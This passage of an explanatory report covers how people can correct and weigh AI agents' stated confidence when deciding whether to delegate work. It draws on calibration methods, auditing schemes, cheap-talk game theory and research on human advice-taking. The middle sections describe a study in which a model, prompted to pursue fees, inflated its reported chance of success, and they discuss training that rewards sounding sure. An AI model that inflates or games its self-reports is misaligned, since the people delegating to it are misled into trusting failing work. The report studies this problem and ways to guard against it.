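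When *b* = 0, the corrected probability is the same whatever confidence the agent states. The best-fitting *a* is then the log-odds of the base rate. For a base rate of 35%, *a* is −0.62, and the corrected probability is 35% whether the agent says 60% or 99%. This is the right correction when an agent's stated confidence is unrelated to its results.

To find *a* and *b*, an analyst takes past reports with known outcomes and picks the values that make those outcomes most probable. Estimating two numbers takes far less data than estimating a separate success rate for every level of confidence, but the method assumes that the relation is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Reports of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst must first move them slightly inwards. The slope is hard to estimate for an agent that nearly always reports the same confidence. Gemini 3 Pro, whose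 estimates before the work averaged 99%, comes close to this.

### What a correction cannot add

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates for finished patches. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but AUROC stayed at 0.58 because it depends only on the order of the estimates, which Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves.

A rough calculation shows that with an AUROC of 0.58, stated confidence is only weak evidence of success. Suppose the scores for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. With a 35% base rate, a score one standard deviation above the average implies about a 41% chance of success, and a score one standard deviation below implies 29%. Even a score two standard deviations above implies only 48%. On these figures, no stated confidence would justify the engineer shipping a patch untested.

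The error of 0.01 is also probably too low. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention using held-out tasks or cross-validation to test the correction on tasks it wasn't fitted to, so they may have measured the error on the same 100 tasks they used for the fit. A logistic fit automatically reproduces the average success rate of its own data. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about five percentage points away from that average, even if the agent and the kind of task stayed the same.

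Corrected scores can stay calibrated on new tasks, though. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) cross-validated corrections for a coding agent built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The corrections were applied to the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, not to a stated confidence. Calibration error was about 0.02 on both Python and database tasks, but 0.11 on command-line tasks. The scores separated successes from failures only weakly on all three kinds of task, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.63. On the Python tasks, their Brier score was 0.247, only slightly better than the 0.250 from stating the 51% success rate every time.

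A low calibration error is poor evidence that a correction is useful. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced each of an image classifier's confidence scores with the classifier's average accuracy. This cut calibration error from 9.4% to 0.2%, while a standard correction cut it only to 2.6%. But the Brier score, on the same scale, worsened from 22.7 to 27.5, while the standard correction improved it to 22.0. They recommend always reporting a measure such as the Brier score alongside calibration error.

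Correcting stated confidence is still worthwhile because decisions depend on the probability as well as the ranking. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that applying Platt scaling to agents' stated confidence in Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, changed AUROC, which measures ranking, by 0.3 standard errors and a score that rewards accurate probabilities by 43. The correction stops the engineer from shipping patches that fail at least half the time.

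Better ranking requires new information. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* obtained some by reading the model's internal activity, which raised the AUROC to 0.71 on Python tasks and 0.84 on database tasks. A customer of a closed model can't read this activity.

Developers can also train the agent on its own outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the reward for each stated confidence depended on its squared distance from the final result. On recorded runs of a simulated shopping task, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. Part of this rise came from the agent's position in the run, since step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80. With both influences removed, the trained confidence still reached 0.81. The gains were smaller in household tasks and text games, where step number and output length predicted success better than the trained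 confidence did.

### Short records

An engineer who has just started using an agent may have only a few results. Suppose the agent succeeded on six of its first eight tasks, a raw rate of 75%. An agent with a true rate of 50% would do at least that well about one time in seven. She also has outside evidence, such as a 35% success rate on comparable tasks.

A Beta prior combines the outside evidence with the real results by treating the outside evidence as a number of imaginary past tasks. If she gives the 35% the weight of ten tasks, it counts as 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures. Adding the real results, 6 successes in 8 tasks, gives (3.5 + 6)/(10 + 8), or 53%. That is high enough for her to delegate the fixes and test the patches instead of writing the fixes herself.

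The weight reflects a judgement about how closely the outside tasks resemble her own. Counting the base rate as 40 tasks would give a 42% chance of success, and counting it as two would give 67%. All three figures lead to the same decision, but a weight of 100 tasks would give 38% and reverse the decision. The choice of weight matters less as her own record grows.

At a weight of ten, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 30% to 75%. This spread doesn't affect her choice on a single task, because each option's expected gain is linear in the probability, so she needs only the average. The spread does matter when she decides how many more tasks to check. If the true rate could be on either side of a threshold, the results of those checks may change what she does for months.

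The outside figure is uncertain too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they selected. Sampling error from a small set of tasks is larger. A rate of 35% measured on 100 tasks is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 45%, a range that includes the 40% threshold.

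The same method works for a single level of confidence. If the agent reported about 90% confidence on all eight tasks, the natural starting point is the corrected value for such reports, which was 47% in the earlier example. With the same weight of ten, six successes in eight would raise the estimate to 59%.

### Records with missing outcomes

The calculations so far assume that the engineer knows how every recorded task turned out. In practice she learns this only for tasks she delegated, and often only for those she checked. Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks. It reports low confidence on 100 of them, and she checks them all and finds that 30 succeeded. It reports high confidence on the other 100, and she checks ten at random and finds that five succeeded.

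- If she counts every unchecked task as a success, the agent's rate is 125/200, or 62.5%.
- If she counts only the tasks she checked, it is 35/110, or 32%.
- If each random check stands for ten tasks, it is (30 + 50)/200, or 40%.

Only the last method, inverse-probability weighting, is unbiased. It weights each checked outcome by one divided by its chance of being checked. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) warns that a plain average of selectively checked outcomes can remain biased.

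The ten patches she checks need to be chosen at random. If she picked the ones that looked suspicious, five failures would be little evidence about the other 90, and an agent that could predict which patches would go unchecked might take advantage of that. Even a random sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, since five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a confidence threshold that adjusts as errors are found. The user checks all work below the threshold and a small random share of the work above it. Finding an error above the threshold raises it, and raises it more when random checks are rarer, because each check then represents more unchecked work. Finding an error below the threshold lowers it slightly. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, as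 errors accumulate, the share of errors that go unchecked approaches the user's chosen target, however badly calibrated the confidence scores are. The guarantee still holds if the scores are corrected as results come in, and these corrections reduced the amount of checking in most of their experiments.

In tests on screening AI responses to harmful requests and on labelling text and images, the share of missed errors was generally close to the target, though slightly above it on one screening test. The guarantee suits a company better than a lone engineer. If she checks 10% of high-confidence work, the proven margin of error stays above five percentage points until the agent has made at least 200 mistakes. An agent that fails 65% of the time would need about 300 tasks to reach 200. The proof also assumes that a check never misses an error.

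Random checks on delegated work cannot show how the agent would do on the work a user keeps for herself. If she delegates only easy fixes, the agent's success rate on them will be too high an estimate for hard ones, even if she records every outcome accurately. To find out how it would do on the work she keeps, she would have to occasionally delegate a task she would normally do herself and check the result.

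### Changes of model or task

A correction is fitted to one agent on one mix of tasks. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), corrected confidence should stay reliable on new data only if they resemble the data used to fit the correction. A new model can also reverse the bias. In the *AgentTime* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its work, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own. Applying the correction for Opus 4.8 to Opus 5's estimates would have made them worse.

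Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide a much larger sample of how corrections vary. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the same logistic formula to trades on two exchanges. On one, Kalshi, slopes ranged from 0.69 for weather contracts within an hour of closing to 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month from closing. With the intercept set to zero, a price of 70 cents implies a 64% chance at the lower slope and 83% at the higher. Le attributes roughly half of the variation across Kalshi's markets to estimation noise, so splitting a record into many small groups can also mislead.

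Sometimes only the base rate changes, because the new tasks are easier or harder. If the likelihood ratios stay the same, the engineer can keep the slope and add the change in the log-odds of the base rate to the intercept. Suppose the intercept of −1.2 in the earlier example came from tasks with a 35% success rate. For tasks with a 60% success rate, the intercept becomes −0.18, and a report of 90% implies a 72% probability of success instead of 47%.

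Doctors often rely on this assumption. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, describes likelihood ratios as largely independent of how common a disease is. The assumption is doubtful for agents. Advani found that agents that failed were more likely to claim success on easier tasks, so a claim of success on an easy task may be weaker evidence than a record from harder tasks implies.

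The correction can also depend on the task. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should ask a person or a tool for help. They started with the log-odds of the agent's own confidence signal and added an adjustment based on the task's text, which in effect gave each task its own intercept. They learned the adjustment from cases in which the agent did get help. In 11 of 12 pairings of model and task, this method needed less help than letting the agent decide for itself, at a matched rate of missed opportunities. A score learned from the text alone did so in all 12. The unadjusted confidence signal was sometimes better than the agent's own decisions and sometimes much worse.

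For a single engineer, it is simpler to keep the old record but give it less weight. When a new version of the agent arrives, she might count 200 past results as only ten, so that new checks soon outweigh them.

### Evidence the Delegator has already used

Bayes' rule also gives the wrong probability if the report repeats evidence the engineer has already taken into account. In the login example from Kaddour and colleagues, the agent justified its first estimate, 72%, partly by noting that the issue was well defined and the error message pointed directly to the problem. An engineer who had read the same message would already have raised her own estimate.

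Suppose a clear error message raised her estimate from 35% to 55%, and Agent D then says "90% or more". Multiplying her new odds by D's likelihood ratio of 4 gives an 83% chance of success, so she ships the patch untested. But that ratio came from all of D's tasks, including those with obscure error messages. Among tasks with clear error messages, D might say "90% or more" on 80% of its successes and 60% of its failures. The ratio is then 1.33, which gives a 62% chance of success, and she should test the patch.

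*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of how decision-makers should use expert opinion, describes the extreme case of a "yes-man" who repeats the decision-maker's own views. Agreement from such an adviser adds no information, however confident it sounds. Agreement among several agents can be similarly misleading if they all respond to the same features of a task.

To measure what the agent's stated confidence adds, the engineer can write down her own estimate before seeing the agent's, then check whether, among tasks she rated alike, those with higher agent confidence succeeded more often. With more data, she can add the log-odds of her own estimate to the logistic formula as a third term. If the agent's confidence adds nothing to her estimate, its slope will fall towards zero.

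### When the quality of the signal is unknown

All of these corrections need records of past outcomes, which don't exist for a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, July 2026) examines how a person can safely use an AI's forecast in that situation. In its basic model, the person's judgement and the AI's signal both track the truth with some error. The person knows how accurate her own judgement is. She also knows how the AI's signal relates to her judgement, because she can easily ask the AI many questions. She doesn't know how closely the AI's signal tracks the truth, so she considers a range of possibilities. She wants a rule whose expected error is no greater than that of her own judgement for every possibility in the range, and smaller for at least one.

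They recommend first removing the part of the AI's signal that her own judgement already predicts, which deals with double counting. She then moves her estimate in the direction of the remainder, using the smallest weight that any possibility in the range would justify:

weight = (*δN* − *γ*) ÷ variance of the remainder

Here *δ* is the lowest covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) that she thinks possible between the AI's signal and the truth. *N* is the share of the variance in her own judgement that is error, and *γ* is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's. With *δ* = 0.4, *N* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.1 and a remainder whose variance is 0.5, the weight is 0.2, so if the AI's signal is one unit higher than her judgement predicts, she raises her estimate by 0.2.

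If *γ* is as large as *δN*, no positive weight on the AI is safe, so she should ignore it. Shared mistakes therefore matter as much as accuracy. When the AI tends to err where she does, its agreement is weak evidence, and relying on the AI makes sense only if it is accurate enough or her own judgement is poor enough.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a project, Byun and Wilder have the decision-maker calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic chance of success. If she was going to refuse, she changes her decision only if the pessimistic chance justifies the cost. If she was going to approve, she changes it only if even the optimistic chance doesn't justify the cost. By analogy, an engineer who would normally test a patch should ship it untested only if even the pessimistic chance of success exceeds 80%.

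They then looked at how often people and AI models make the same mistakes, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Recalibrating the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts left it at 0.154. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and adding the AI's forecasts reduced the error slightly, from 0.00524 to 0.00510. Prompting the model to think differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

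These were forecasts of outside events, and engineers' errors about an agent's work may overlap less with the agent's own. The standard is also cautious, because it protects the engineer against the worst case in her range but ignores signals that would probably help. She can relax it by recording the outcomes of random checks, which reveal the one relation that the model treats as unknown. Byun and Wilder show that once she knows this relation, any signal that adds to her own judgement can improve her estimate, even if she and the AI often make the same mistakes.

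## What if the agent gains when people delegate to it?

The corrections described so far assume that an agent's errors are fixed, like those of a badly adjusted scale. They can fail if the agent gains whenever someone delegates to it, because its reports may then depend on how the Delegator will use them. For example, a company that charges per task may earn more from an agent that reports 90% confidence than from one that reports 35%.

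### Reports that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, nobody can verify it and it commits the sender to nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a different outcome. They found that whenever neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy (an equilibrium), the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

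In a standard example, an agent knows its chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An engineer decides what share of a large job to give it. She wants the share to equal the chance of success, the agent's owner wants it to be 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual share and the one it wants. If she believed the exact figures the agent reported, it would add 10 points to each. She would learn to subtract the 10 points, and the agent would then add more.

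A coarse report can still be credible when the two sides want different shares of the job delegated. The agent reports only whether its chance of success is below or above 30%, and the person delegating gives it 15% or 65% of the job, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the chance is exactly 30%, the agent's owner would ideally give it 40%, which is equally far from both shares, so the agent gains nothing by misstating its range. If the two sides' ideal shares differ by only 5 points rather than 10, the agent can credibly report one of three ranges. If they differ by 25 points or more, the person delegating learns nothing from the report.

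Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the extreme cases. If the sender and receiver of a message have common interests, the sender can reveal everything, but if their interests are exactly opposed, the receiver does no better than if she ignored the message. An agent that earns a fee for every delegated task gains from delegation whether its chance of success is 15% or 85%. If one report leads the engineer to delegate and another doesn't, the agent will always make the first, so a single report carries no information about its chance of success.

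Reports can be more informative if the sender loses something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a range with cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold facts but can't lie, at the other. An agent that someone uses repeatedly may lose later work if it inflates a report.

### How the Confidence Game works

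Arghal and colleagues built their two-round Confidence Game around that loss. In their experiments, the payoffs match those in the login example when no check is available, so the user should delegate only if the chance of success exceeds 60%.

1. The agent is either honest or strategic, and either more or less able. The user knows only the odds of each.
2. Each round brings an easy task, on which the agent has an 85% chance of success, or a hard one, on which it has a 15% chance. The more able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and the less able one 20%. Only the agent knows which kind of task it has.
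3. The agent reports 85% or 15%. An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one makes whichever report will earn it more in fees over the two rounds.
4. The user delegates the task or does it herself. If she delegates, the agent earns its fee even if it fails.
5. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates. She then updates her beliefs about its honesty and ability, and they carry over to the next round.

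### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes every report. A strategic agent with a hard task can report 85% confidence and collect the fee. If the agent fails, she blames bad luck, since an agent that honestly reports 85% still fails 15% of the time. The agent loses nothing by bluffing, so it will bluff, and she will be wrong to believe every report. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. In the last round, the agent has no later fee to protect, so if a high report wins the task, every strategic agent will make one.

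Delegating may still be worthwhile. If the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be more or less able, half of all tasks are easy. If strategic agents always report 85% confidence, the user gets that report on every easy task and on half of the hard ones. The agent succeeds at 62% of these tasks, which is just enough to justify delegating.

In the first round, a strategic agent weighs the current fee against the next one. When the user delegates only after a high report, the result depends on how much trust she would keep if strategic agents always bluffed.

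| The user would still trust the agent | The agent always inflates | The agent inflates on some hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success or a failure | Always | Never |
| After a success but not a failure | If the current fee matters more than 85% as much as the next | If it matters less than that |
| After neither | If the current fee matters more than the next | If it matters less |

The 85% in the middle row is the chance that a bluff on a hard task ends in failure and costs the agent the next fee. A more patient agent has to bluff only some of the time, because if it always bluffed, a single failure would end the user's trust. If it never bluffed, the user would blame failures on bad luck, and the agent could then bluff without penalty.

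Patience may not reduce bluffing by much. With the even odds above, a patient agent in equilibrium bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. If strategic agents bluffed less often, people would conclude from a report of 15% that the agent was probably less able, and they would not give it the next task. When strategic agents bluff often, they give fewer low reports, so a low report becomes a sign of honesty.

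A strategic agent can also under-report, by giving low confidence on an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user thinks a task is at least as likely to be easy after a low report as after a high one. Honest agents report every easy task as easy, so the user can think this only if she believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. In equilibria with under-reporting, the strategic agent reports every easy task as hard and also reports some hard tasks as easy.

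### What a model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, play the strategic agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, asking about each kind of task 20 times per combination. The model reported an 85% chance of success for 56% of the hard tasks and for 98% of the easy ones.

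The model inflated its reports less often than the theory predicts. In 16 combinations where the user was willing to trust the agent and the current fee had the greatest weight, a strategic agent would always have inflated on hard tasks, but the model did so on 72% of them. It may have underestimated how likely the user was to accept a high report. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing implied, on average, a 68% chance of acceptance in cases where she was certain to accept.

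The incentive doesn't explain all the inflation, though. In 36 combinations, the user trusted the agent so little that no report could affect the agent's fees. The model still reported 85% confidence on 38% to 53% of hard tasks, depending on the weight given to the current fee. It may have misjudged the user or been playing the role in its prompt, which said it was strategic and that a strategic agent's report need not be true.

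The model inflated its stated confidence on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, depending on which of five prompt wordings it received. The main result uses the lowest figure. The researchers excluded a sixth wording, which described only the payoffs, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some of them several times, both with an ordinary prompt and inside the game.

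| | Ordinary prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports that were multiples of 10% | 10% | 94% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because answers became less accurate. If accuracy had stayed at 72.6%, overconfidence would have been about 13 points. The researchers could not identify why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

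The reports also became less informative. The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers halved, and 56% of reports in the game were exactly 100%. This bunching resembles the coarse messages in Crawford and Sobel's theory, although the experiment didn't test whether the same mechanism caused it.

Given the engineer's costs, a report of 90% or more would justify shipping a patch untested if such reports were right 86.8% of the time, as they ordinarily are, but not if they were right only 74.0% of the time. Recalibration would correct the stated confidence but would not restore its lost ability to separate correct work from incorrect work.

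### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain from delegation is lost to inflation, defining that gain as how much better off a user is with an honest agent than with no agent. When the agent reports the way the model was measured to, a user who takes every report at face value loses 68% of the gain. A user who knows exactly how often the agent inflates still loses about 48% of the gain, or 71% of what the trusting user loses, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

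An agent's stated confidence becomes less informative when the agent inflates it. Suppose a strategic agent receives 100 easy and 100 hard tasks and inflates its confidence at the measured rates. It reports 85% confidence on 98 of the easy tasks and 56 of the hard ones, but it succeeds on only 59.5% of these 154 tasks.

- With an honest agent, the user delegates the 100 easy tasks and gains 2,500 compared with doing everything by hand.
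- If she believes the strategic agent, she delegates all 154 and loses 70.
- If she knows how often it inflates, she delegates nothing. This avoids the loss of 70, but she still misses the gain of 2,500, because the reports can't tell her which of the 154 tasks are easy.

Part of the loss in this game is unavoidable only because the user can't check the work and has to rely on the agent's report. If the engineer can test each patch for 10 and redo the failures for 50, she gains 1,505 by delegating and testing all 154, or 60% of what an honest agent would provide.

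The 68% also depends on assumptions about the agents. It averages over mixtures of honest and strategic agents, and two-thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed full inflation instead of measuring it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are of the more able kind. Even if all of them are, she loses 36% of the gain. Once more than 73% are of the more able kind, the trusting user does better than a sceptical one who knows how agents inflate but underestimates their ability.

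### How far the game resembles real delegation

The second round stands for all later dealings between user and agent, which is a reasonable simplification. A more serious limitation is that the user considers only the current round, so she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. An engineer could make bluffing riskier for the agent by trying it on low-stakes tasks first or checking a random sample of its work.

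The user is also represented by a formula that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Real users may forgive failures that the formula would count against the agent, or drop an agent after one bad result. The equilibrium rates of inflation could then be too low or too high.

The experiments also supplied the motive, since the prompt described the fee, told the model to maximise its payoff and assigned it the strategic role. The results show that one model will inflate its confidence when told to pursue fees, but they can't show that agents in ordinary use have that aim. Whether those agents face similar pressure depends on how developers train them.

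### Whether training on human approval has the same effect

Many developers train models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training favours responses it scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down admissions of uncertainty, and that this therefore teaches models to sound sure whether or not they know the answer. The paper offers no new measurements.

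*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested five reward models on four sets of questions, comparing plain answers with answers that expressed uncertainty. In 19 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the hedged version of a wrong answer outscored the plain version less than half the time. For one reward model on school mathematics, it did so in only 0.7% of cases. In 15 of the 20, a hedged right answer outscored a plain wrong one less than half the time. Training against such a reward model would discourage hedging even where it was warranted. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias, raising the 0.7% figure to 60.2%.

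Training can also make a model overconfident without rewarding it for human approval. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models with several reward functions and found that rewarding only correct answers generally produced the most overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training a model to imitate correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on preferred and rejected answers made calibration worse. On the classification tasks, the rejected answers were simply incorrect labels, so the worse calibration there didn't come from people preferring confident prose.

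There is good reason to think common training methods inflate confidence, but less reason to think they produce the calculating agent of the Confidence Game. In training, a rater judges a response that already exists and doesn't pay a fee for choosing to delegate. Such training seems more likely to make a model sound confident in general than to make it adjust its stated confidence to the user's trust. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) fits this view. On its single task, the stated confidence of five of six leading models either had no relation to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong, but average confidence differed reliably from model to model.

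If an agent misstates its confidence out of a stable habit, a Delegator can use its record to correct later reports, but a strategic agent may change its reports once she starts correcting them. Developers could make real agents more like the one in the game by rewarding them directly for how often users accept their offers of help.

### Paying for accuracy

Developers can also reward accurate reports. A proper scoring rule assigns a reward to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and the expected reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one. The rule is strictly proper if every other stated probability has a lower expected reward.

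Xuan and colleagues started from one such rule, which gives a reward of 1 − (1 − *q*)² after a success and −*q*² after a failure. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 35%.

| Report | Payment after a success | Payment after a failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.5775 | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| 90% | 0.9900 | −0.8100 | −0.1800 |

The agent loses 0.3025 by exaggerating, which is the square of the 0.55 by which it overstates its chance. The loss from any false report is likewise the square of the error, whether the report is too high or too low.

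The guarantee fails if the agent also gains from the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony indoors if rain is likely. A forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier adjusts the payment so that it and the forecaster's stake in the decision together form a proper scoring rule. This requires the mayor to know how large that stake is.

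*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) keeps the scoring rule unchanged and raises the threshold for approval. Suppose approval is worthwhile above a 40% chance of success, as in the login example with a check, and the agent values approval at 0.09 on the scoring rule's scale. Overstating by 30 percentage points lowers the agent's expected score by exactly 0.09. If the Delegator approves only reports of 70% or more, an agent with a true chance between 40% and 70% will report 70%, while one below 40% would lose more from exaggerating than it would gain from approval. The Delegator then approves the right tasks even though many reports are false. But anyone who used the 70% as a probability would be misled, and to set the threshold she has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy.

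### When the report decides what anyone observes

That solution scores every report, including those on tasks the Delegator turns down. In ordinary use, she may never learn how the agent would have done on those tasks. A proper scoring rule can then encourage false reports even if the agent has no other stake in the decision.

Suppose the engineer delegates only when the agent reports at least a 40% chance of success, and the agent receives a score only for delegated tasks. An agent with a 35% chance gets no score if it reports the truth. If it reports 40%, it gets the task and an expected score of 0.12. Now suppose the rule gives penalties instead, −(1 − *q*)² after a success and −*q*² after a failure. The agent then does best to report less than 40%, even when its true chance is 85%, because turned-down tasks carry no penalty. The two rules create opposite incentives here because the report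 determines which tasks are scored; they would create identical incentives if every task were scored.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, nobody sees how solar would have done, and she earns nothing for the correction. If she also falsely calls wind hopeless, the company chooses solar, and she expects to gain 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

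Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every available action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that having two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score can reduce the randomness needed. Chen and colleagues also show that, for many kinds of preference, a decision-maker can pay a single expert to recommend the best action honestly without randomising, but the decision-maker then doesn't learn the probabilities.

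A developer can avoid the problem in training by running every task regardless of the agent's report. An engineer who randomises at work will sometimes delegate tasks that the agent will probably fail. If the agent's actual chance of success is 15%, delegating a task unchecked costs her 45 more on average than doing it herself. Delegating it with a check costs 12.5 more, so doing that for one in ten such tasks would add an average of 1.25 per task.

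## What did research on human advisers and automated systems find about stated confidence?

The engineer in the earlier examples applies Bayes' rule to each report, but real delegators may not. Before AI agents existed, psychologists studied how people respond to confident advice from other people and from machines. In their experiments, people mostly followed confident advisers until they saw evidence of mistakes, and they checked for mistakes less often when an adviser sounded confident.

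### Estimate, advice, revision

Much of this research uses the judge-adviser experiment. The judge, an ordinary participant, estimates something such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice measures how far the judge moves towards the adviser:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

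The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it. If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears 180 from an adviser and settles on 162, they have moved 12 of the 30 pounds toward the adviser's estimate, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.4.

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, because averaging the two opinions cancels some of the error. The typical weight in published experiments is about 0.4. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting, which is separate from the discounting of an agent's reports described earlier. A common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's.

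Giving advice slightly too little weight does little harm. When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 leaves 50% of the variance in the judge's original error, and a weight of 0.4 leaves 52%. Ignoring the advice or adopting it outright leaves the variance unchanged.

An average of 0.4 can hide these extremes. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, sorted over 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Delegation forces a similar all-or-nothing choice, because the engineer can't ship part of a patch. She can compromise only when she estimates the agent's chance of success, before she makes that choice.

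*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice. It argues that their caution may still be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting too readily can do serious harm. Such caution would help against an AI agent that gains from delegation.

### Why people prefer confident advisers

People discount some advisers more than others. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's 2001 account of the research, the advisers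 judged 24 stocks, and two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

Price and Stone attribute the preference to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence even affected how many correct predictions the students thought the adviser had made.

Following this heuristic can lead people to favor the worse adviser. Suppose two advisers both pick the right direction for 70% of stocks, but one always states 70% confidence and the other 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.27. The second is worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% every time.

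### When people see the mistakes

The students in the stock experiments had to work out each adviser's accuracy from many separate predictions. People respond differently when a mistake is obvious. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes their second experiment, in which 103 people assessed two witnesses to a car accident. The participants first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

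MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude from similar experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when that evidence is unavailable or has to be bought.

In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each stranger, they divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound ranges, received advice, and revised their answer. More accurate answers earned more lottery tickets. Participants were told that the advisers, who were fictional, had seen full-length photographs, which gave them good reason to listen. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones stated 30%. On the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight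 after each answer. The accurate advisers were always right, and the inaccurate ones were always off by two to four ranges.

Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if not. Inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if not. Overconfidence therefore hurt an adviser's credibility once people could see the errors.

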